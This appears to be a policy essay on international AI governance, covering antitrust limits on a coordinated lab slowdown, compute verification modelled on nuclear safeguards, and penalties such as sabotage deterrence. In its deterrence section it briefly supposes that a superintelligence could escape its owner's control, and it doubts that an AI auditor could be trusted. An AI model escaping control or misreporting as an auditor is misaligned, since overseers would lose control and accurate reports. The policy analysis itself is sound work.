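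Secrecy is another obstacle. The federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which is separate from the Accord and based on an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Until he does, foreign governments can't judge whether it is strict enough to rely on.

### When slowing down together is illegal

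American antitrust law makes it risky for rival laboratories to agree on their own to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways in which laboratories could cooperate, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling compute and pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Such tests are fairly easy to defend because they do customers little harm. A joint pause is much riskier because it looks like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. Felstead adds that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating.

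On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The consumers want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The consumers call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

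A good motive may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. There is also reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

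Several kinds of relief are on offer, and as of the September complaint, Congress had granted no exemption.

- **A broad exemption.** AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one to cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as digging a moat against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to legislate.
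- **Official guidance.** Most of the antitrust experts in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge their plan. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its panel included a call for regulation in advance. A letter of this kind binds neither courts nor private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the consumers' lawsuit.
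- **Existing routes.** Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that current law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is also a vice chair of the task force that set the Accord's deadlines. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they do want structured safety talks.

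A broad exemption would be dangerous, as critics say, because companies allowed to agree on pace could use the same meetings to agree on prices or keep out a newcomer. An American exemption would also not protect them from European or Chinese competition authorities. A treaty is a cleaner solution, because if each government sets the limit by law, the laboratories don't need to agree with each other. The complaint stresses that no agency had compelled the companies' conduct. Rivals would still need to discuss technical details, but they could do so with officials present and published minutes.

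### What role companies should have

Companies keep their influence even under a law, because they know more about frontier models than the officials who regulate them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA, which rates other countries' regulators, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight.

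Money adds to the problem. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At the signing of the pact, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it. The donation isn't evidence that Brockman bought anything, but it is a reason to decide the companies' role in an oversight body before choosing its members.

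| Role | What it offers | What can go wrong | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observer: attends and submits papers | Early warning that a rule is unworkable | Companies lobby delegations in private | The airlines' association at ICAO |
| Adviser: helps write tests and standards | Knowledge of unreleased systems | A laboratory favours tests its models pass | Companies in the UN telecommunications agency's study groups |
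| Voting member: helps decide the rules | Companies may accept rules they voted for | They can block or weaken limits on themselves | Employers in the International Labour Organization |

Giving employers a vote works tolerably in the International Labour Organization because workers have an equal one, with each group holding one of the four votes in a country's delegation. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the workers, and the few leading laboratories share an interest in loose limits and in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the laboratories should not have a vote on limits.

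Denying companies a vote is not enough, because their representatives can still sit on national delegations. The research group InfluenceMap found in 2017 that 31% of the countries at a meeting of the UN shipping agency's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. An AI body would need to bar laboratory employees from delegations, or at least publish who pays each delegate.

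Companies would be most useful as advisers on technical questions, as long as the body publishes their advice and no laboratory advises on its own case. The regulator should not rely on this advisory role for information about unreleased models. If the licence requires companies to hand over test results, the regulator can get them without offering influence in return.

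## Checking compliance in time

A laboratory's test results are useful to a foreign government only if it can trust them and gets them in time to respond. An agreement is not worth keeping if breaches can stay hidden for too many months. Nuclear inspectors have worked to similar deadlines for decades. They decide how much missing material would matter, estimate how fast a state could turn that amount into a weapon, and try to inspect often enough to notice a loss before the weapon could be made.

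### Deadlines for plutonium and uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for waste. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the quantities below and the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The inspection goals come from the 2001 edition, and the agency has since moved towards inspection plans tailored to each country.

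| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium, such as most power-station fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

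Even the strictest goal is a little loose, because a state could make the components in three weeks and inspectors might take a month to notice. But the estimates of production time assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

The inspectors also accept some uncertainty. They check samples, and in 2001 they chose the sample size to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a loss, depending on how thorough the check had to be. They usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

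### A significant quantity of computing

For AI, the significant quantity could be an amount of training compute. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. (Anthropic wants to lower the American reporting threshold to the same level.) The table shows how long a secret project would need to reach 10^25 FLOP with chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The last column assumes algorithmic efficiency triples in a year.

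| Secret chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time for the same capability a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 39 days |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 9 hours |

Real training runs take two or three times as long as they would if the chips worked at full speed, which they rarely do. Even so, a project with 10,000 chips could finish between monthly inspections, so large sites would need continuous monitoring. The amount of computing that matters also keeps shrinking, whereas the IAEA's corresponding figures for plutonium and uranium are the same in both editions of its glossary.

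The nuclear method still works fairly well for large clusters. The most advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Inspectors can also check a declared chip count by sampling. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see 230 chips chosen at random by serial number, they have a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only ten chips are missing, they would have to check about 20,000 for the same chance.

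Inspectors have to count the chips, confirm their location, and account for how they were used between visits, because a chip can be used for forbidden work overnight and still be in its rack when the inspector arrives.

The nuclear comparison fails for algorithms and copied weights. A better training method may fit on a page, and it lowers the significant quantity for everyone who learns it. If someone steals a copy of a dangerous model's weights, the equivalent conversion time is close to zero, because the training is finished and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Finding the theft a month later would be too late, so an agreement has to prevent it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring it closely.

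### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest study of the subject. It covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A government that says it is complying makes four claims that others have to check.

- The work it declared is the work its chips actually did.
- That work obeyed the rules.
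- Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter.

A violator will choose whichever claim the other parties are worst at checking. If inspectors would catch a false statement about the first three claims with 90% probability but an undeclared data centre with only 30%, the system as a whole has about a 30% chance of catching a violator, and spending more on checking the first three would hardly help.

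Checks can be useful without being certain. Scher and Thiergart suggest making a forbidden run take at least a hundred times as long. If monitoring left a violator with 100 secret chips instead of 10,000, the run that takes 12 days in the table would take more than three years.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart give more weight to simple registers and inspections. The table groups the methods from both studies by the work involved. Its speeds are rough estimates, since few of these methods have been tested against a determined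 government.

| Method | What it shows | Readiness in late 2026 | Intrusiveness | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Could start within a year | Low | Weeks to months |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are there | Could start as soon as governments agree | Moderate | Days to months, depending on the schedule |
| Hardware-based reporting | Where chips are or what they are doing | Not yet secure enough against a state | Low for location, high for code and data | Minutes to days |
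| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run produced the declared model | Partly developed | High, unless the data stay sealed | Days to weeks |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites and false declarations | Already in use | High, and needs no consent | Days to years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Could start within months | Moderate | Days to years |

### Counting and visiting

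A register records each chip's owner and location, and the owner updates it when a chip is sold, moved or destroyed. Inspectors then visit data centres to check a random sample, and cameras watch the chips between visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also make sellers check who their customers are, as banks do.

Registers and inspections need political agreement more than new technology. New chips are the easiest to track, because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track, because there are millions of them and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. The longer a register is delayed, the more chips inspectors would later have to find.

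Inspectors could also use satellite images and electricity records to search for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart think this might work for sites with more than about 50,000 chips, but they trust it less than tracking the chips. There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, most without AI chips, and better methods of distributed training let several smaller sites work as one.

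### Hardware that reports

Hardware could provide the fastest warning. A chip could show roughly where it is by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places, since a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. More ambitiously, it could keep a signed record of the code and data it used. This record would be the most direct evidence of what the chip did, but only if the chip's owner could not forge it.

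Current chips probably don't meet that standard when the owner is a powerful state. Chip companies tend to prioritize speed and early release over security, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily trust chips designed by the other's companies. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could design them for security and attach them to existing chips. The simplest example is a power meter. If a data centre drew 80 megawatts when its declared work should need 60, the operator would have to explain the difference. But power meters are imprecise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Devices that read the data passing between chips could reveal more, but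 the best versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location reporting built into chips was at least two years away. They thought a secure device beside the chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. Little of this work seems to have happened quickly. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no attention. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach and expected another $2–10 million for the wider field.

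In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location, but a customer who wants to cheat can decline to install it. If serious work began in January 2027, the estimates suggest that governments could not rely on such hardware until 2029 or 2030. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely at first on registers, visits and people.

### Repeating part of the work

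Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The laboratory saves the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, run the same code on the same data, and see whether they get nearly the same result.

Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 intervals and the laboratory has lied about 50 of them. If repeating an interval always exposes a lie, inspectors need to repeat about 45 to have a 90% chance of finding one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating those 45 would take 1,000 trusted chips about 52 days, or 10,000 chips about five. A shortage of trusted chips could therefore delay a finding by weeks.

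Repeating a run supports only the first of the four claims, that the declared work happened. Researchers still need better ways to tell genuine records from records designed to pass the test. A rule that depends on what a model can do also needs capability tests, which are imperfect.

### People who know

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Inspectors could interview them about a narrow, agreed list of subjects. A whistleblower programme could also let employees see part of what their company has declared. An engineer who knows that a cluster ran for three months would then notice if the company had declared only one. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer or government to stop staff from speaking.

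The more people who know about a breach, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 people who know has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a breach, which is a reason to start early.

These figures may be too optimistic for a police state. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons network, employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior scientist defected until 1989, more than fourteen years after the ban on such weapons took effect. Interviews could have exposed the programme sooner only if the Soviet Union had let inspectors speak to staff in private.

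Arrangements for giving outsiders access are further along than secure hardware. Anthropic's work with outside evaluators helps show that companies can admit outsiders and keep operating, though admitting evaluators the company accepts is much easier than admitting inspectors from a rival state.

Intelligence agencies can look for all four kinds of violation without permission, and they can tell inspectors where to look. But a government may be unwilling to publish what its spies found, because doing so could expose the spies, and other countries may not believe an accusation without the evidence. Small countries would have to rely on the United States and China to monitor each other.

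### Why a state may refuse inspectors

A country may reject even a reliable inspection, because inspectors who learn enough to reassure their own side may also learn things that help that side attack the country or build better weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. For an agreement to hold, the chance of detecting secret arming must be above a minimum, which rises if arming would be quick or would greatly change the balance of power. But the more the first state opens itself to inspection, the more the other learns about its weaknesses. Beyond a certain level of openness, the watching state gains more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If reaching the minimum chance of detection requires more openness than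 that, no agreement is possible.

Suppose Washington needs access to 30 Chinese data centres to be confident that China is complying, but with access to more than 20 it would learn enough to cripple China's AI industry. No number of inspections would then satisfy both sides. If a new inspection method revealed less unrelated information, so that China could safely open 40 sites, any number from 30 to 40 would satisfy both.

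In the model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. Inspection methods that protect secrets could therefore help an agreement more than methods that only detect more cheating.

Coe and Vaynman support this with three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

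Iraq had given up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies treated the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding, and the United States invaded in 2003. Obstructing an inspection is therefore not proof of guilt, and an AI agreement has to allow for this in its rules for responding to a suspected breach.

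Earlier researchers blamed domestic politics for failed arms control more than Coe and Vaynman do. Coe and Vaynman reply that intrusive inspections could satisfy politicians who distrust an agreement, if those inspections were safe to accept. That is plausible, but governments can also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid limits they dislike, and outsiders have trouble telling this excuse from a real concern.

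AI inspections would reveal fewer military secrets than missile inspections on an army base, because private companies own many of the data centres. But the chips that inspectors want to check also hold the model weights and training methods that a rival would most like to steal. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors therefore have to learn something about a chip's work to tell whether it is military or civilian.

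### Checking without seeing the secrets

Arms control offers a partial solution to the problem of inspecting a site without seeing everything in it. Under the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, American inspectors spent years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they examined what came out of the gate without going through the plant. AI inspectors could similarly receive the answer to an agreed question without seeing all the information behind it.

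The technical version is called confidential computing. A laboratory supplies its encrypted model, inspectors supply encrypted tests, and a chip decrypts both only for a program the two sides have approved. The program might release only "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to prove where the result came from. The laboratory doesn't see the test questions in advance, and the inspectors never see the model's weights.

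Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But the method is only as secure as the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A trial with a willing company does not show that the method would survive an attack by a state.

A jointly secured computer room depends less on the laboratory's chips because the inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the result. The laboratory controls the outer room and everything that leaves it, so it knows its model weights stay inside. This could be the best place to repeat parts of a training run. It requires building and staffing special sites, but governments could start without waiting for a new generation of AI chips.

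Some limits can be checked without looking at code. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, which takes little outside communication, but would be very inefficient at joining a huge training run. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without seeing the model. This looks particularly useful for an early agreement, because it needs only small changes to existing technology. It would do less to stop AI systems from carrying out research, since much of that work is done by running finished models.

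An AI auditor might eventually examine a laboratory's code, report one agreed result and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. Both governments would first have to trust the auditor, and today's methods for aligning AI are not good enough for them to take its trustworthiness for granted.

Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that block forbidden work. These would combine checking with enforcement, but whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could shut down a rival's industry. If an agreement used such chips at all, it would need to require several parties' approval before anyone could turn one off.

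### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq faced such intrusive inspections in the 1990s because earlier ones had failed. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors given special powers by the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting.

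The IAEA's ordinary inspections checked whether Iraq still had the nuclear material it had declared, but did little to establish whether it had declared everything. In terms of the four claims, they covered declared work and largely missed undeclared sites, which more frequent visits to the same rooms would not have revealed.

In response to the discovery, the agency began Programme 93+2 in 1993, a reform that aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. It requires them to declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

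The Additional Protocol came forty years after the IAEA's founding and six years after the discovery in Iraq. States also had to accept it one by one. A Hiroshima for Peace review covering inspections up to June 2022 notes that 45 countries with full inspection agreements still had no protocol in force. For those countries, the IAEA could conclude only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

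There is a reasonable case for beginning with weak powers, since more governments may join, inspectors can gain experience, and a scandal may later persuade members to accept stronger ones. The IAEA grew stronger in this way, but that depended on discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme before Iraq had a bomb, and the discovery followed a war fought for other reasons. An AI agency might not get such a warning, or might get it when a rival was only weeks from an irreversible lead.

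An AI agreement could still start with simple tools. Chip registers, random visits and private interviews would be enough for the first months, with secure hardware added as engineers finish it. But the original text should include the right to investigate undeclared sites, because a government with something to hide has little reason to grant it later.

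## Making breach and withdrawal costly

Inspectors who find a secret data centre can only report it. Other governments then have to impose penalties that outweigh what the violator gained from the breach. Research on treaties suggests that most agreements work poorly when nobody can impose such penalties.

### Do penalties matter?

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed studies of treaties' effects. Poirier told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records. They found 224 studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for a combined analysis of 53 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In other fields, including security and the environment, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion.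 Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

Some treaties may do harm. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. A government could sign an AI treaty for the same reason and let its laboratories continue as before.

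These results are evidence against an AI body that can only inspect and publish. They don't prove that adding penalties would make such a body effective, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The review also covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out most American-Soviet arms control agreements, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China.

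Many scholars in the 1990s thought penalties hardly mattered, because states usually keep their treaties without much enforcement and most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. A treaty that asks states to do roughly what they would have done anyway needs few penalties, and its high compliance rate is poor evidence about more demanding treaties.

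In one example, two countries would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a violator would lose the other country's cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In this example, even a permanent loss of cooperation supports a cut of only about 37%.

The White House Accord requires little in this sense. The companies will probably hire their auditors on time, but that won't show they would obey a limit that stopped them from finishing their next model.

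Sanctions are a poor response to honest mistakes. If a laboratory exceeds a compute limit by 3% because it misread the counting rules, sanctions could start a quarrel that does more damage than the breach. A treaty can send small or unclear breaches to consultation, with a short deadline, and reserve penalties for hidden sites and false declarations.

### Six penalties compared

A penalty deters much less if it comes late. In the earlier example, a party earns 15 a month by cheating, 3 by complying and 1 after the agreement collapses. To deter a breach, the other parties must be able to discover it within about 3 months. If sanctions also cost the cheater 10 a month from discovery, the other parties have about 13 months to discover the breach. If governments argue for a year before imposing those sanctions, they have about 9 months.

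| Penalty | Who can apply it | Speed | Harm to the punisher | Is the threat believable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denying chips and cloud access | The United States and the few countries that make chips or chip-making equipment | Days for cloud access, a year or more for chips | Lost sales | Against most countries, but less so against China and hardly at all against the United States |
| Closing markets | Any large economy | Weeks to months | High if the violator is a big trading partner | Against small economies |
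| Withdrawing shared benefits | Whoever supplies them | Days for a hosted service | Low | Against followers, but not the leader |
| Matching suspension, in which other parties drop their own limits | Any party that was holding back | Days to start, months to catch up | More danger for everyone | Yes, because the punisher may want to race anyway |
| Automatic return of sanctions | One party can start it, but every trading partner has to join in | About a month in Iran's case | The same as for the sanctions themselves | Only if trading partners cooperate |
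| Sabotage | States with strong cyber or military forces | Hours to months | Retaliation, possibly war | Disputed |

Denying chips works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it has. If its rivals' computing power doubles every year while its own stays fixed, then after three months it still has 84% of the computing power it would have had by keeping pace, and after a year it has half. A violator close to finishing a dangerous model would hardly notice. Washington has also used much of this penalty on China already, most recently in November 2026, and it can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. To make the threat work again, it would have to sell China more chips, which would make a Chinese breach more dangerous. Licences that expire would stop the chips sooner, but Beijing is unlikely to depend on chips that Washington can turn off.

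A threat to close markets is believable against a small country but doubtful between the United States and China, because both would suffer. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and by mid-May they had cut most of the increase.

Matching suspension, in which the other parties stop complying once one party breaks the agreement, is the most credible threat, but it may not undo the violator's gain. If a laboratory has trained in secret for four months, rivals who restart on the day of discovery are still four months behind. Governments can also be slow to respond this way. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until 2019, after Russia had deployed the missile.

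The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism, called snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure that sanctions returned, even if other members wanted to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions legally returned a month later. However, Russia and China refused to recognise them, and snapback could not make Iran's trading partners cooperate.

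*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers automatic penalties. A country would fit some of its valuable assets with a mechanism that disables them if the country breaks its promise, such as a kill switch on the power supply of important military data centres. The country could try to evade the penalty by building new AI systems without the mechanism, so the discovery of such systems would also trigger the switch. The penalty would be fast and hard to veto, but a false alarm could disable a country's defences during a crisis, and few governments would accept that risk.

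### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage could stop a project already under way, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Under this strategy, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, so it has a reason not to try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like MAIM may arise by default, without any treaty.

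MAIM assumes that states would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the owner of a superintelligence might invent weapons quickly enough to disarm other countries' nuclear forces, and that no promise of peaceful use would reassure those countries. Critics answer that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does research without people, and that the AI could also escape its owner's control.

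Rivals must then be willing to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that governments already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, but they may be less willing to launch missile strikes. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity, though they think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect the threat to work only temporarily, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to build.

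The attacks also have to work. Frontier data centres are vulnerable because they are large, hot and difficult to bury, and most laboratories have weak security. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably cause only delay, because developers can restart from a saved copy of a model. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined state, but say it would force that state to spend heavily on protection.

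The most damaging objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose acting when a huge fleet of AIs is designing its successors without human help. But laboratories automate research gradually, and foreign governments may not be able to see how far they have got, a problem described in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Threats are supposed to win access for inspectors, but MIRI points out that a government needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

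Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. They note that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But that example concerns a sudden, obvious attack, and vague red lines seem less useful against a laboratory that automates slightly more of its research every month.

Finally, the threat of sabotage has to make the leading state back down. RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 5, success is worth 100, and sabotage works 90% of the time. Trying is still worth 5 on average, which is a 10% chance of 100 minus the cost of 5. Rivals can deter the state only if sabotage works more than 95% of the time or if they threaten to hurt it in other ways, which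 makes war more likely.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds that deterrence would work if the United States were in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down. All three must happen for deterrence to work, which puts the overall chance at about 25%. These figures are personal guesses.

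Sabotage would also make a poor official penalty for a treaty body, because it conflicts with verification. A government that expects strikes on its data centres has good reason not to tell inspectors where the centres are. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of security at laboratories, so that cyberattacks remain possible. Weaker security would also make dangerous models easier to steal.

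Two RAND proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival builds. Better defences could make a government less desperate to race, but Frelinger and Mueller don't intend their strategy to slow anyone down.

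### Iran, Syria and Russia

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which has now faced almost every kind of penalty. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment work in August 2002, and the IAEA had reported breaches by late 2003. The UN did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006. The evidence was good enough three years earlier, but the major powers were unwilling to act on it.

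*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how sanctions eventually helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran cut back its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A state has little reason to comply if it is penalised anyway, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

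In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has not let the IAEA inspect. Inspectors have also not returned to the bombed sites. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

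By November the agency was asking Iran for "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

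Iran is obstructing the inspectors, but its fear that their findings could guide the next attack has some basis. The bombing gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out, so its opponents now lack evidence, though they are quite willing to act. A strike on a secret AI data centre could also lead a country to shut inspectors out, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

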